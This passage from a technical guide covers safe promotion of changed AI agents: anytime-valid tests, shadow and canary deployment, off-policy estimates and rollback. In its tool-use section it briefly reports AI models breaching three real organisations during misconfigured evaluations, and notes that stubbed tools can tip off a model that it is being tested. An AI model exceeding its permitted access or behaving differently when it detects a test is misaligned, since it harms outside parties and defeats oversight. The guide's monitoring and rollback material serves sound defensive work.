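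How much of this is due to anytime validity is less clear. ZayxShawn also tried an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks, and with a planted improvement it matched the sequential test exactly on accepted and false changes. The sequential test's advantage there was early stopping. The planted improvement was so large that almost any sensible test would have found it. When a milder harmful instruction lowered the score by about 18 points, PACE recovered 14 of them and keep-if-higher recovered all 18, but 17% of the changes keep-if-higher accepted were false.

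Forty tasks would be too few to detect an improvement as small as the support agent's. With λ = 1/2, a candidate needs at least eight wins to reach 20, even with no losses. The two versions of the support agent disagree on fewer than four tasks in 40 on average, so PACE would reject nearly every candidate of this kind, whether or not it was better.

PACE's 5% guarantee applies to each candidate separately and, as ZayxShawn states, doesn't limit the chance of a false promotion somewhere in the whole run. A correction for multiple tests was so cautious with this little data that, at its strictest setting, it missed the planted improvement. ZayxShawn concluded that testing each candidate at 5% was enough in practice. That may be reasonable for a short run of low-effort prompt changes, but not for hundreds of candidates.

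### Repeated looks and redesigned candidates

Anytime validity covers repeated checks of the same candidate as new observations arrive, but not new candidates designed using results from the old observations. These cases are easy to confuse because both involve returning to the same test repeatedly.

The bet is fair only if, before each task, a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most an even chance of winning a disagreement. A freshly drawn task meets this condition, but one that helped shape the candidate may not. Suppose the incumbent fails 8 of the shop's 40 development tasks, and an engineer reads those failures and writes the eight correct answers into the prompt. The new candidate wins those eight tasks and loses none of the others. With λ = 1/2, its wealth reaches 1.5⁸, or about 26, so it passes even though it may be no better for any other customer.

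The engineer knew the outcomes before the betting started, so the game wasn't fair and Ville's inequality didn't apply. Raising the pass mark from 20 to 25 wouldn't have helped.

| What the operator does | What a 5% anytime-valid test guarantees | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Checks one candidate repeatedly as new tasks arrive | At most a 5% chance of a false promotion | Nothing |
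| Tests many candidates, each on new tasks | At most 5% for each candidate | An error budget for the whole run |
| Tests candidates designed from earlier results on the same tasks | Nothing | New tasks, or a method that accounts for what the results revealed |

PACE's experiments belong at least partly in the last row, because every candidate was tested on the same 40 tasks. ZayxShawn's theorem treats each candidate as fixed, with its own stream of evaluations, and leaves the effect of adapting to earlier results to be tested empirically. Sun and colleagues propose a method for reused sets that accounts for this effect directly by counting possible decision histories.

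### An error budget for a whole run

An operator who has new tasks for every candidate can extend the guarantee to the whole run by raising the pass mark. If a candidate's share of the error budget is δ, its wealth has to reach 1/δ. Dividing 5% equally among 50 candidates gives each a share of 0.1% and a pass mark of 1,000. With λ = 1/3, the support agent's wealth would reach 1,000 after about 1,360 tasks at its average rate, a little more than twice the 590 needed for a pass mark of 20.

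Each candidate also has to start with a wealth of 1. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which presents the Statistical Gödel Machine, describes a rule that carries wealth over from one round to the next and accepts a candidate whenever the running total reaches the pass mark. The rule's guarantee holds as long as every candidate is worthless. But if a good candidate finishes with a wealth of 34 and the next candidate starts with that amount, the next candidate is above the pass mark of 20 before it has attempted any tasks.

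The same rule fixes λ at 1, so it stakes everything on each observation. That can work for small differences in accuracy between training runs, which Wu and colleagues measured. But with right-or-wrong scores, a single loss would leave the shop with nothing, and later wins could not recover it.

A more useful idea in *SGM* is to use the error budget only when a candidate reaches the confirmation stage. Screening used separate data, so candidates that failed it used none of the budget. In a test with a planted 4-point gain, the first confirmation received a share of about 4.1% and accepted the change. A schedule that used some of the budget every round had only about 1.4% left by its first confirmation, in round 3, and never accepted the change. This was a single trial of each schedule, so chance may explain some of the difference.

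### Sengupta's certificates

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine and tries to make such guarantees work for an agent that designs its own changes. The agent, SEA, keeps its language model frozen and changes only a small component that steers the model, along with the prompts, tools and limits around it. Every decision produces a certificate that records the outcome and how much of the error budget the decision used.

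Part of the design deals with runs of unknown length. The schedule in *SGM* needs the number of rounds in advance. Sengupta gives the k-th test a share of

δₖ = δ₀ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1))

where δ₀ is the whole budget and 3.39 makes the shares add up to it over an endless series. Sengupta points out that a plausible-looking version with 2 in place of 3.39 would overspend by 69%, turning a 5% budget into about 8.5%. With the correct version, the pass mark for a bet like the shop's would be about 33 for the first candidate, 3,900 for the tenth and 52,000 for the fiftieth. At the average rate of growth with λ = 1/3, the support agent would need about 680, 1,600 and 2,100 tasks.

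This extends error control from each candidate to the whole run if each test is valid. It does not guarantee that the tests stay valid when the agent designs candidates from its own results.

SEA's gate for changes to the prompts and tools runs both versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain from a confidence sequence. It then subtracts a correction:

corrected bound = lower bound − ε × W

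W measures the distance between the two versions' score distributions. For right-or-wrong scores, it is the gap between their success rates. The change passes the gate if the corrected bound is no lower than a small permitted loss.

The correction is meant to account for the way a promotion can change the tasks themselves. For example, a support agent that becomes good at refunds may attract more refund questions. The correction does little about overfitting. The candidate with eight memorised answers appears 20 points better on the 40 development tasks, so W is 0.2. If ε were also 0.2, the default elsewhere in Sengupta's system, the correction would remove only 4 of the 20 points, even though the whole gain might be spurious. The operator also has to choose ε, because Sengupta knows of no way to estimate it during a run with a guarantee on the estimate.

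Sengupta describes the combination of methods as an empirical construct and leaves open whether it still controls false promotions when an agent generates its own proposals. Sun and colleagues count Sengupta's method, along with PACE and *SGM*, among those whose guarantees require each candidate to be independent of the test data.

The experiments don't settle this either, because the gate never accepted anything. Sengupta ran SEA on 52 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. GPT-5.5 solved 34 with the full system, compared with 29 for a control that had the surrounding machinery but none of the learning algorithms. The gate was off in the full-system run because one round of it took about 90 minutes, while the other scheduled parts took about 7 minutes combined.

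In another run, Sengupta switched on only the gate. The gate accepted no changes, so the agent was effectively the same as the control, yet it solved 36 problems, seven more than the control and more than any other version. That difference is larger than the five-problem gain credited to the full system, and a paired test on 52 tasks would have had trouble distinguishing either difference from chance.

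## Shadow deployment on live inputs

Sealed tasks are collected and labeled before the test, while shadow deployment tries the candidate on the messages customers are sending now. The serving program copies all or a sample of these messages to the candidate and logs its answers, but customers receive only the incumbent's answers.

*TensorFlow-Serving* (Olston, Fiedel and colleagues, 2017), an early account of shadow deployment by Google engineers, describes software that loads trained models and answers requests with them. When a new version arrives, the operator can let the old one keep answering every request and copy a sample of the requests to the new one. Once the operator trusts the new version, the software unloads the old one. Olston and colleagues call this a canary, a name engineers now usually use for trials in which some users receive the new version's answers. They note that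 running both versions raises peak hardware use, and that some models are too large for two versions to fit in memory together.

### What live inputs add

Live messages include questions customers started asking this week, and they arrive at the real rate. Suppose the new prompt makes the support agent look up every order twice. This adds a second to each reply on sealed tasks run one at a time, but on a busy Monday the lookups form a queue, and some customers would wait a minute. The shop would also learn what the candidate costs per message on the real mix of short and long conversations.

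Live messages don't come with correct answers, so somebody still has to judge the results. The shop can reduce this work by comparing decisions first, since only disagreements show which version chooses better. If the two versions make the same choice between a refund, a replacement and referral to a human colleague on 880 of 1,000 messages, staff only have to judge the other 120, preferably without knowing which version made which choice. This doesn't help with judging the wording of replies, since two versions almost never write the same text.

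Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested whether a shadow stage finds faults that isolated tests miss. Their case study on embodied agents used a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. For each of the three skills, they prepared six harmless upgrades and eight with deliberate faults, such as broader permissions or weaker recovery from errors. Candidates first ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with set tasks and artificial disturbances. In the shadow stage, the candidate and the old version received the same stream of inputs, but only the old version controlled the arm. The table gives the average number of detections per seed (one randomised repetition) over five seeds.

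| Fault | Found in the sandbox | Found only in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable retrying | 0 | 8 |
| Drift towards breaking policy | 24 | 17 |
| Stalls and timeouts | 18 | about 7 |
| Weaker recovery | 6 | 0 |

Qin and colleagues report that 40% of all detections came from the shadow stage, which gives the figure of 7. The sandbox missed all the retry faults because they appeared only under the timing of the continuous stream. The percentages are weak evidence about other systems because the "live" stream was a simulation and the researchers built the faults. Each seed had 24 faulty candidates but about 80 detections, so the table must count some candidates more than once.

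### What the customer never sees

Customers don't see the replies a candidate writes in shadow, so those replies can't annoy or please them. If the candidate writes longer replies, the log records their length but not whether customers would read them, follow them, or give up and telephone.

The problem grows after the first turn. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel hasn't arrived. The candidate would ask for the order number, while the incumbent apologises and suggests waiting two days. The customer answers the incumbent. If the program copies this second message to the candidate, the conversation contains a reply the candidate didn't write and lacks the answer to its question. The second turn therefore tests how well the candidate takes over the incumbent's conversations, although once deployed it would be continuing its own.

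Shadow deployment also can't reveal the effects of actions that only the candidate would have taken. If the candidate would have refunded an order but the incumbent refused, nobody finds out whether the refund would have resolved the customer's problem.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

For a single decision, an operator can sometimes fill this gap from the incumbent's own records. This works only if the incumbent chooses partly at random, so that it sometimes does what the candidate would have done.

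Let x be a situation, a an action and r the reward, say 1 if the customer's problem is settled and 0 if not. The incumbent takes action a with probability h(a|x), and the candidate would take it with probability π(a|x). Write P(x) for how often situation x occurs and r(x, a) for the average reward of a in x. Summing over all situations and actions, the candidate's expected reward is

V(π) = Σ P(x) π(a|x) r(x, a)

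Multiplying and dividing by h(a|x) changes nothing:

V(π) = Σ P(x) h(a|x) × [π(a|x) / h(a|x)] × r(x, a)

The second line averages the rewards from cases the incumbent handled, after multiplying each reward by the weight w = π(a|x) / h(a|x). This is called importance weighting. If the candidate would take an action three times as often as the incumbent on the same input, the reward for that action is multiplied by three.

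Suppose the shop has 1,000 complaints about damaged goods. The incumbent offered a replacement with probability 80% and a refund with probability 20%. The candidate would offer a replacement with probability 40% and a refund with probability 60%.

| Offer | Cases | Settled | Weight | Settled × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 800 | 600 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 300 |
| Refund | 200 | 180 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 540 |
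| Total | 1,000 | 780 | | 840 |

The incumbent settled 78% of the complaints, and the estimate for the candidate is 84%, although the candidate handled none of them. Estimating the candidate's rate this way adds noise, because 200 refunds have to represent 600. The standard error of the 6-point gain is about 2.9 points. A trial that gave each version 500 of the complaints would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, but an unproven candidate would have handled half of the complaints.

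The calculation fails if the incumbent never takes an action that the candidate might take, because the logs then contain no outcomes for that action to reweight. For example, if the incumbent follows a fixed rule such as "always replace items under £20", the shop has no record of what happens when those items are handled differently. The program also has to log the probability of each choice at the time it chooses.

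### Gated deployment

Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, turn this estimate into a promotion rule called gated deployment. The candidate stays in staging while the incumbent keeps serving and collecting data. After each case, the method updates a confidence sequence for the difference V(π) − V(h). The operator replaces the incumbent with the candidate if the lower end rises above zero, and discards the candidate if the upper end falls below zero.

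The interval comes from bets like the shop's earlier ones against each possible improvement v. Every case multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ₁(w − 1) + λ₂(wr − r − v)

The last bracket contains the weighted reward minus the reward that the incumbent earned. If v is the true improvement, this bracket averages zero, so the bet is fair. The first bracket also averages zero, because the weights average 1 over many cases (in the table, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3). Even so, betting on it made the intervals narrower in the experiments of Karampatziakis and colleagues, because the extra bet helps to correct for samples with too many large weights.

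They tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, where the action is to name a digit and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. The incumbent was a simple classifier and the candidate a more flexible one. The incumbent guessed at random a tenth of the time, so every digit had at least a 1% chance of being chosen and no weight could exceed 100. The candidate's true gain was about 17 percentage points. At an error level of 1%, the lower bound on the gain rose above zero after an average of 657 images over five runs. A direct trial, in which both versions served, needed 440 images, or 220 for each version.

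Waiting in the staging area therefore took about 50% more cases. If the candidate had been the worse version, the direct trial would still have served it 220 cases, while gated deployment would have served it none. The incumbent's random guesses probably account for about 7 of the 17 points, since a random guess is right only one time in ten. An operator who added such guesses to a live system only to make the estimate possible would be harming users.

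The estimate also improves if the operator has a model that predicts the reward of each action. The weighted data is then needed only to estimate the prediction's errors. In the digit data, this raised the lower bound substantially but loosened the upper bound somewhat. Splitting the bets between the versions with and without the prediction kept the better bound on each side.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) removes several restrictions. The incumbent may change during the trial, for example by learning from each case, provided that the program has its current probabilities. The operator also doesn't need to know the largest possible weight. In the paper's example, a trial assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the treatment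 are therefore 5 and a few are 1,000. A method based on the largest possible weight has to allow for 1,000 throughout, while the paper's method adapts to the variation that actually occurs.

They also cover rewards that change over time. In a simulation where the candidate's value jumped after 1,000 cases, an interval designed for a constant value stopped containing the true average, while one designed for changing values still contained it. To compare two versions, they derive an interval for the difference, which avoids the extra width that comes from combining two separate intervals.

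Waudby-Smith and colleagues let situations drift and depend on earlier situations, but not on the actions taken. This condition fails if, for example, the incumbent makes a customer a poor offer and the customer writes again the next day because of it. The interval then no longer describes what would have happened if the candidate had been deployed from the start.

### Why the weights fail over long conversations

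If the operator treated a whole conversation as one case and multiplied the weights of its decisions, the estimate would still be correct on average but too noisy to be useful.

In the complaints example, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2. As a rule of thumb, n weighted cases carry about as much information as n divided by the average squared weight unweighted cases, so 1,000 single decisions carry about as much as 500 unweighted ones. If each conversation contains several independent decisions of the same kind, the average squared weight doubles with each decision. With five decisions each, 1,000 conversations carry about as much information as 31 unweighted ones, and with ten, about as much as one.

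The reason is that almost all the weight falls on conversations the incumbent hardly ever produces. An ordinary conversation with eight replacements and two refunds has a weight of 0.5⁸ × 3², or about 0.035. One with ten refunds has a weight of 59,049, but the incumbent would produce it about once in ten million conversations. The log almost certainly contains none, so the estimate is usually too low. If the log does contain one, it dominates the estimate.

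The problem is worse for text because a language model chooses every token, or piece of a word, in a reply, and the weights for those choices multiply. Even if the average squared weight were only 1.05 per token, it would be about 17,000 for a 200-token reply, so the shop would need about 17,000 logged replies to learn as much as it would from one reply by the candidate.

The shop can still estimate what would happen if the candidate made only the first decision and the incumbent handled the rest. To do this, it weights only that decision and records how the whole conversation ended. The estimate may be enough to choose a rule for sending customers to a human colleague, but it isn't enough to justify replacing the agent that writes the replies.

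### When the candidate only observes

No outcomes are missing if the candidate's decisions don't affect events. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) studies such a case, in which an AI system proposes changes to a monitoring program's rules. For example, a hospital rule might require staff to record an intervention within a set time after a low blood oxygen alarm. A revised rule can run on the same alarms as the active one, and the program observes how each alarm actually ended.

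In Lanotte's procedure for certified activation, a separate program freezes the candidate and then uses only events that begin afterwards, while the old rule stays in force. The program counts an alarm only after the full response time has passed, so quick successes don't enter the record before slow failures. The candidate takes over when two anytime-valid lower bounds pass their thresholds, one for the success rate over all alarms and the other for the rate in a protected group, such as those a clinical protocol treats as critical. Each successive change gets a smaller share of a fixed error budget.

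The second threshold matters because the average can be good even when one group does badly. In a simulation with 30,000 alarms, the proposed rule gave staff more time to respond. Staff met the rule for 95% of all alarms but only 61% of the critical ones, which made up a tenth of the total. A test of the average alone activated the rule after 3,321 alarms, while the two-part test never activated it.

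Checking a small protected group requires many cases overall. With a required success rate of 90% and Lanotte's error settings, the program needs 928 cases from the group even if every one succeeds. If one case in a hundred belongs to the group, the program must wait for about 92,800 cases in total. In another simulation, a candidate with a true success rate of 92%, above the 90% requirement, did not pass within the time allowed in any of 100 runs.

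The certificate covers the events used to test the candidate. Lanotte points out that extending it to events after activation requires assuming that conditions stay stable. For most AI systems, activation can change those conditions because people respond to the new version.

### Agents that use tools

The operator of a shadow run can simply discard a candidate's text, but an agent that issues refunds or sends emails has already acted before anyone reads its log. The operator has to intercept these actions, and each way of intercepting them changes what the shadow run tests.

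| Treatment of an action | What the candidate receives | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Block it | A refusal, or the run ends | Everything after the first action |
| Stub it | An invented response, such as "refund issued" | Errors and delays of the real tool |
| Replay it | The response that the incumbent's identical call received | Any path with a different call |
| Send it to a test copy | A response from a copy of the shop's database | Banks, couriers and other outside services |

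The operator should run the shadow copy with credentials that can't change anything and without a route to outside systems, because an instruction not to act isn't a sufficient barrier. Mistakes in this kind of isolation have had real consequences. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

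Even tools that only read data can distort the comparison. Suppose the incumbent refunds an order and the candidate looks up the same order two seconds later. The candidate sees that the customer already has the money, so it offers nothing. A scorer who compares the two replies might record a failure for the candidate. To avoid this, the program has to save the state of the order when the message arrives and show that state to both versions.

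Stubs can also reveal that the system is being tested. Live messages lack many of the clues found in artificial tasks, but a stubbed refund tool that responds instantly and never fails is a clue.

Replay also fails when the candidate makes a call that the incumbent didn't, because there is no recorded response to return. Those cases are the most likely to show which version is better. Suppose 850 of 1,000 shadow runs finish on replayed responses and 150 stop at a call with no recorded response. If the shop scores only the 850, it may conclude that the versions perform equally well because it has dropped most of the conversations in which they behaved differently. It should rerun the other 150 on a test copy, or have staff judge the candidate's next step in each.

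## Canary deployment and rollback

In a canary deployment, the candidate answers a small, randomly chosen share of live requests, and the incumbent answers the rest. This can show how customers respond to the candidate's replies, which shadow deployment can't. Because the candidate's bad replies now reach customers, the operator needs a way to notice harm quickly and a tested way to roll back to the incumbent.

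### Splitting the traffic

Suppose the shop handles 2,000 conversations a day and gives the candidate 5% of them, or about 100. The serving program hashes each customer's account number together with the trial's name and converts the result to a number from 0 to 99. Customers with a number from 0 to 4 get the candidate. A returning customer gets the same version throughout the trial. The next trial has a different name, so a different set of customers will get the candidate.

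If the program assigned each message separately, both versions would reply in the same conversation, and nobody could tell which had solved the problem. Assigning whole conversations is better, but a customer whom the candidate misled on Monday might get the incumbent on Tuesday, still misinformed. Ham, Lindon and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Based Confidence Sequences*, call this a carryover effect. Assigning by customer avoids most of it but requires a larger sample, because one customer's conversations tend to have similar outcomes. If each customer starts three conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, the shop needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many conversations as it would if the outcomes were independent.

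Some effects spread between customers. If the candidate refers more people to human staff, the queue grows for the incumbent's customers too, and the comparison understates the damage. To avoid this, ride-hailing and delivery companies use switchback experiments, which switch a whole city between versions at random. A switchback at the shop would expose every customer who wrote during the candidate's hours, so it isn't suitable as a first trial.

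### Why the control group must run at the same time

Lindon and Malek, in *Anytime-Valid Inference For Multinomial Count Data*, explain the need for a simultaneous control with an example from the statistician Abraham Wald. Two guns fire at a target in gusty wind. If they fire together, the wind affects both equally, so the gun with more hits is probably the better one. If they fire on different days, the difference in hits may be due only to the weather. Similarly, if we compare this week's canary with last week's incumbent, we may mistake the effects of a courier strike for a fault in the candidate.

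Running both versions at once doesn't ensure a fair comparison if the operator changes the traffic split during the trial. Operators usually ramp the candidate, raising its share in steps, say from 1% to 5%, 25%, 50% and finally 100%. Ramping can create a false difference between the versions when the operator pools results across steps. Suppose two equally good versions each solve 85% of problems in an easy week and 75% in the hard week that follows, and the operator raises the candidate's share between the two weeks. The candidate's pooled success rate will be lower because a larger fraction of its problems comes from the hard week.

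| Version | Easy week, 5% canary | Hard week, 50% canary | Both weeks added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 595 of 700 | 5,250 of 7,000 | 75.9% |
| Incumbent | 11,305 of 13,300 | 5,250 of 7,000 | 81.6% |

The candidate appears nearly 6 points worse because most of its conversations came from the hard week. The shop can compare the versions within each week, or use the estimate of Ham and colleagues, which corrects for the changing share. If Y is a customer's outcome and p was the chance of getting the candidate at that moment, each customer contributes

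Y / p if the customer got the candidate, or −Y / (1 − p) if the customer got the incumbent

In the example, dividing the candidate's successes by the shares turns 595 into 11,900 and 5,250 into 10,500. The incumbent's totals are the same, so the estimated difference is zero.

Ramping also reveals problems that depend on load. For example, the support agent's extra order lookups might cause no delay at 5% of traffic but a long queue at 50%. The operator should set the length of each step in conversations rather than days, since a quiet weekend provides little evidence.

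### What the loss of pairing costs

On the sealed tasks, both versions attempted every task, and the ties added no noise. In a canary, each request goes to only one version, so the shop never learns whether the other would have done better. The variance of the comparison, per task or per request to each version, is

paired: 0.09 − 0.03² ≈ 0.089

separate groups: 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.301

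The canary therefore needs about 3.4 times as many requests per version as the paired test. To match the precision of 1,000 sealed tasks, each version would need about 3,400 conversations, which would take the candidate 34 days at 100 a day.

The shop can shorten this by using all the remaining traffic as the control group. The estimate of the incumbent's success rate then has almost no noise, and the candidate needs only about 1,700 conversations. Ham and colleagues also describe how to reduce noise using data from before the trial. If the type of question and the customer's history predicted 30% of the variation in outcomes, the candidate would need about 1,200 conversations. A 50% split would be faster still, at less than four days, but half the customers would get a version not yet tested on customers.

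An operator with a good sealed result can use the canary mainly to look for harm and to measure outcomes that sealed tasks don't cover, such as whether customers write back the next day. The operator doesn't have to prove the 3-point gain again.

### Netflix's sequential canary tests

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix tests new versions of its apps. Netflix developers had been rerunning ordinary statistical tests during canaries to catch problems early. The researchers simulated this by comparing two identical versions, testing after every pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of 100 runs, while the new sequential test raised none.

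Netflix also wanted to detect changes that leave the average the same. Suppose the shop's incumbent always replies in 4 seconds, while the candidate replies in 2 seconds nine times out of ten and in 22 seconds otherwise. Both average 4 seconds, but with the candidate, one customer in ten would wait much longer.

The method of Lindon and colleagues estimates, for every time x, the share of requests that each version finishes within x. It then puts a band around each version's estimates that holds for every x and every sample size at once. After n observations, the band extends this far on either side:

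0.85 √[ (ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/a)) / n ]

Here e is the base of natural logarithms and a is the version's share of the error budget. The test raises an alarm if, at any x, the top of the candidate's band falls below the bottom of the incumbent's. In the example, this would eventually happen at x = 10 seconds, where the incumbent has finished every reply and the candidate has finished only 90%. But the candidate is better at 3 seconds, so a developer still has to judge whether the change is acceptable.

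A separate rule ends the trial without an alarm. The developer chooses a tolerance in advance, and the test approximately accepts the candidate once the bands rule out a larger shortfall. Without this rule, the trial of a harmless candidate could run forever.

In one Netflix case, the test measured the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The p-value fell below 0.01 after about 65 seconds. At 100 seconds, the data showed that the median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In the other case, a bug stopped several kinds of device from playing anything, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11.08 seconds. Netflix's earlier method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases.

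These times depend on Netflix's heavy traffic. With a 5% error level, the formula requires about 3,200 requests per version to detect the 10-point gap in the shop's example, and the shop's canary would take a month to collect them. A smaller operator needs a narrower test, such as checking only the share of replies slower than 10 seconds.

### Counting events

The second Netflix case relied on a count, because the apps report each successful start but not each failure. Lindon and colleagues compared the gaps between successive events, assuming that the distribution of gaps stays the same during the trial. Lindon and Malek drop this assumption by looking only at which version each event comes from. If r is the ratio of the candidate's event rate to the incumbent's and both get the same traffic, then

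P(next event comes from the candidate) = r / (1 + r)

The evening rush multiplies both rates by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The test is a bet like those the shop placed on sealed tasks, except that its odds are updated after each event. If S of the first m events came from the candidate, the bet assigns a probability of (S + 1)/(m + 2) to the next event coming from the candidate.

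In another Netflix canary, this method took less than a second to detect a fault that would have affected about 60% of devices. If those devices couldn't play anything, r would be 0.4, and only 29% of events would come from the candidate. The evidence would then pass the 5% mark after about 50 events on average.

For the support agent, counting only solved problems would require about 5.4 times as many conversations as comparing success rates, because the number of solved problems varies with the number of customers who write. Counting only unsolved problems would require 1.2 times as many. Counts therefore work best for events that are uncommon but not extremely rare.

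The same test can check the traffic split. In Lindon and Malek's example, a system should assign 10%, 40% and 50% of people to three groups, but a fault changes the proportions to 10%, 30% and 60%. The test detects the fault after 144 people. An uneven split can make a candidate look better than it is. If the candidate crashes on difficult messages before the program writes a log entry, those failures are missing from the data, and the only sign may be that the candidate has fewer conversations than it should.

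### Limiting harm

Managers often care more about harm to the people in the trial than about a candidate's average effect on all future customers. Ham and colleagues designed their confidence sequences to estimate the effect on the people in the trial. The method treats each person's outcome under each version of the system as fixed and relies only on the random assignment, so the results remain valid when customers or conditions change during the trial. The confidence sequence they recommend in practice is asymptotic, so it is less reliable after only a few dozen people.

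In one Netflix trial with 500,000 potential customers, the manager planned to stop if the new version lost more than a set number of them, such as 10,000. In another trial, with 30,000 people, the researchers calculate that their method would have stopped after the first 100. The shop could set a similar limit. If the confidence sequence after 200 canary conversations shows that the candidate is between 4 and 16 percentage points worse, the candidate has left roughly 8 to 32 extra customers without a solution. If the limit is 20, a cautious shop would stop now, because the number may already exceed it.

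Stopping a canary should require less evidence than promoting a candidate, because a wrong stop only causes a delay. Suppose the candidate actually solves 70% of problems and the shop treats the incumbent's rate of 80% as known. A bet designed for this 10-point drop would, at its average growth rate, multiply its wealth by 10 in about 80 conversations. By then, the candidate would have failed about 8 customers whom the incumbent would have helped. If the shop instead required a wealth of 1,000, the threshold for promotion when it divides a 5% error budget among 50 candidates, it would need about 245 conversations, and the candidate would fail about 25 such customers.

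The rules for stopping and promotion also differ in timing and in what they measure. A sharp rise in errors can justify stopping after ten minutes. Promotion requires more than ten minutes of Monday morning data, however good the results, because weekend customers may ask different questions. The shop should watch many fast signals for harm, such as errors, delays, complaints and requests for a human. It should base promotion on the few outcomes it named in advance, even if they take a week to measure.

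### When nothing goes wrong

A canary with no serious failures may simply have been too small to contain one. If a failure happens with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The table applies this to a failure such as showing one customer another customer's address.

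| Conversations without a failure | Time needed at 100 a day | Upper bound | Possible failures at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 3% | 60 a day |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 0.3% | 6 a day |
| 10,000 | 100 days | 0.03% | 3 every 5 days |
| 30,000 | 300 days | 0.01% | 1 every 5 days |

After ten days without such a failure, the shop still can't rule out six a day once every customer gets the candidate. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a canary of 1,000 conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing a failure.

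The shop may check this bound as often as it likes, as long as it counts from the start of the trial. Counting from the most recent failure would be wrong, since a long stretch without failures will eventually occur by chance. The bound also assumes that someone would notice a failure. If customers rarely report a wrong address, the log may show no failures even when some have occurred. For rare and serious failures, an operator is usually better off relying on tests that deliberately provoke them and strict limits on what the candidate may do.

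### Rollback as a procedure

Rolling back a change to an AI system can require restoring much more than the old model. Alenezi argues that a rollback should restore the whole configuration, including search indexes and any data transformations the model depends on. Lonkar adds the format of stored memory, tool versions and the state of traffic routing. At the shop, leaving any one of these out of a rollback could cause a new fault.

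| What the shop forgets to restore | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The old model follows instructions written for the new one |
| Memory format | The incumbent can't read notes that the candidate saved about customers |
| Tools | The old prompt sends a refund in pounds to a tool that now expects pence |
| Search index | The old model searches an index built for the new one and finds the wrong articles |
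| Routing | Customers in the middle of a conversation keep getting the candidate |

Memory is often the hardest part to roll back. Restoring a copy from before the trial would erase everything customers told either version since then. The shop can avoid this by writing notes in both formats during the canary, or by preparing a program that converts new notes back to the old format. Lonkar recommends testing the recovery procedure in advance, which would show whether the conversion works.

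Lonkar also says that a canary needs a stop condition and a person or program with clear authority to stop it. The shop could sensibly let the monitoring program or any engineer on duty stop the trial without approval, and let only the person responsible for the release restart it. The candidate must not be able to change itself during the trial, because customers would then use a version that never passed the sealed test. Afterwards, the log should include which versions ran, how many customers got each, what triggered any rollback, and what staff did to repair the damage.

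The old version can replace the candidate in live use while the candidate stays available for testing. In the simulated robot system of Qin and colleagues, a hard rollback removes the candidate from use immediately, while a soft demotion keeps it available for sandbox and shadow tests. Soft demotion helps engineers study the fault without exposing anyone to it.

### When the trial itself crashes

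The program that runs a canary can fail before it decides whether to promote the new version or roll it back. Qin, Boukhers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ICAN-DEPLOY* on a simulated robot arm whose skills, such as grasping, each have a version number. Their system keeps one record of the active versions and another of versions on trial. Promotion copies the trial version into the active record in a single step, and rollback clears the trial record.

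The researchers deliberately crashed the code that reports the canary's measurements partway through each of 50 trials. In all 50, the system caught the error, cleared the trial record and returned to the old version. Without that safeguard, the trial version stayed active after the trial ended in all 50 runs.

The safeguard is error-handling code inside the same program, so it can't run if that program stops or the machine loses power. ICAN-Deploy also keeps a running trial's state only in memory and doesn't resume the trial after a restart. An operator can cover these cases by giving the candidate a permission that expires after a minute unless a separate program renews it. If the renewals stop for any reason, traffic returns to the incumbent automatically.

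ICAN-Deploy is designed mainly to keep a robot's certified identity constant during upgrades. It computes the identity hash from the names of the skills and several policy files, but not from the skills' version numbers. Over 100 trials, the hash never changed, whereas a variant that included the versions produced three hashes per trial. A constant hash simplifies record-keeping but, as the researchers acknowledge, gives no information about behaviour. A new version of the grasping skill could use much more force under the same identity. The operator therefore still needs the hash of the frozen candidate from the sealed test.

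### Actions that rollback can't undo

Restoring the old configuration stops further mistakes but does not undo earlier ones. If the candidate wrongly refunded 40 orders, a rollback does not recover the money. Lonkar advises operators to identify irreversible actions before the trial starts and to prepare compensating actions for the rest.

The support agent's actions differ widely in how fully they can be undone. Staff can completely correct an order's status. They can follow a misleading email with an apology and the right information, though the customer may already have acted on it. They can't take back an address sent to a stranger. The shop could let the candidate change order statuses freely, hold its refunds for an hour so that a rollback can cancel them, and require a person to approve any message that contains personal data.

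Lonkar suggests setting such limits according to the risk of the change, before anyone has seen its test results. A change to the agent's greeting could start with 5% of traffic and no special approval. A change to its refund permissions could start with a person approving every refund, however well the candidate had scored.

### How often rollback works

Qin and colleagues measured rollback in their simulated robot system by activating upgraded skills and then adding sensor noise, delaying the motors, moving the objects, or doing all three. The system restored a safe working state in 79.6% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points across five randomised repetitions of 48 attempts each. About 49 of the 240 attempts failed. Success rates varied little by type of disturbance, from 78.3% to 81.7%.

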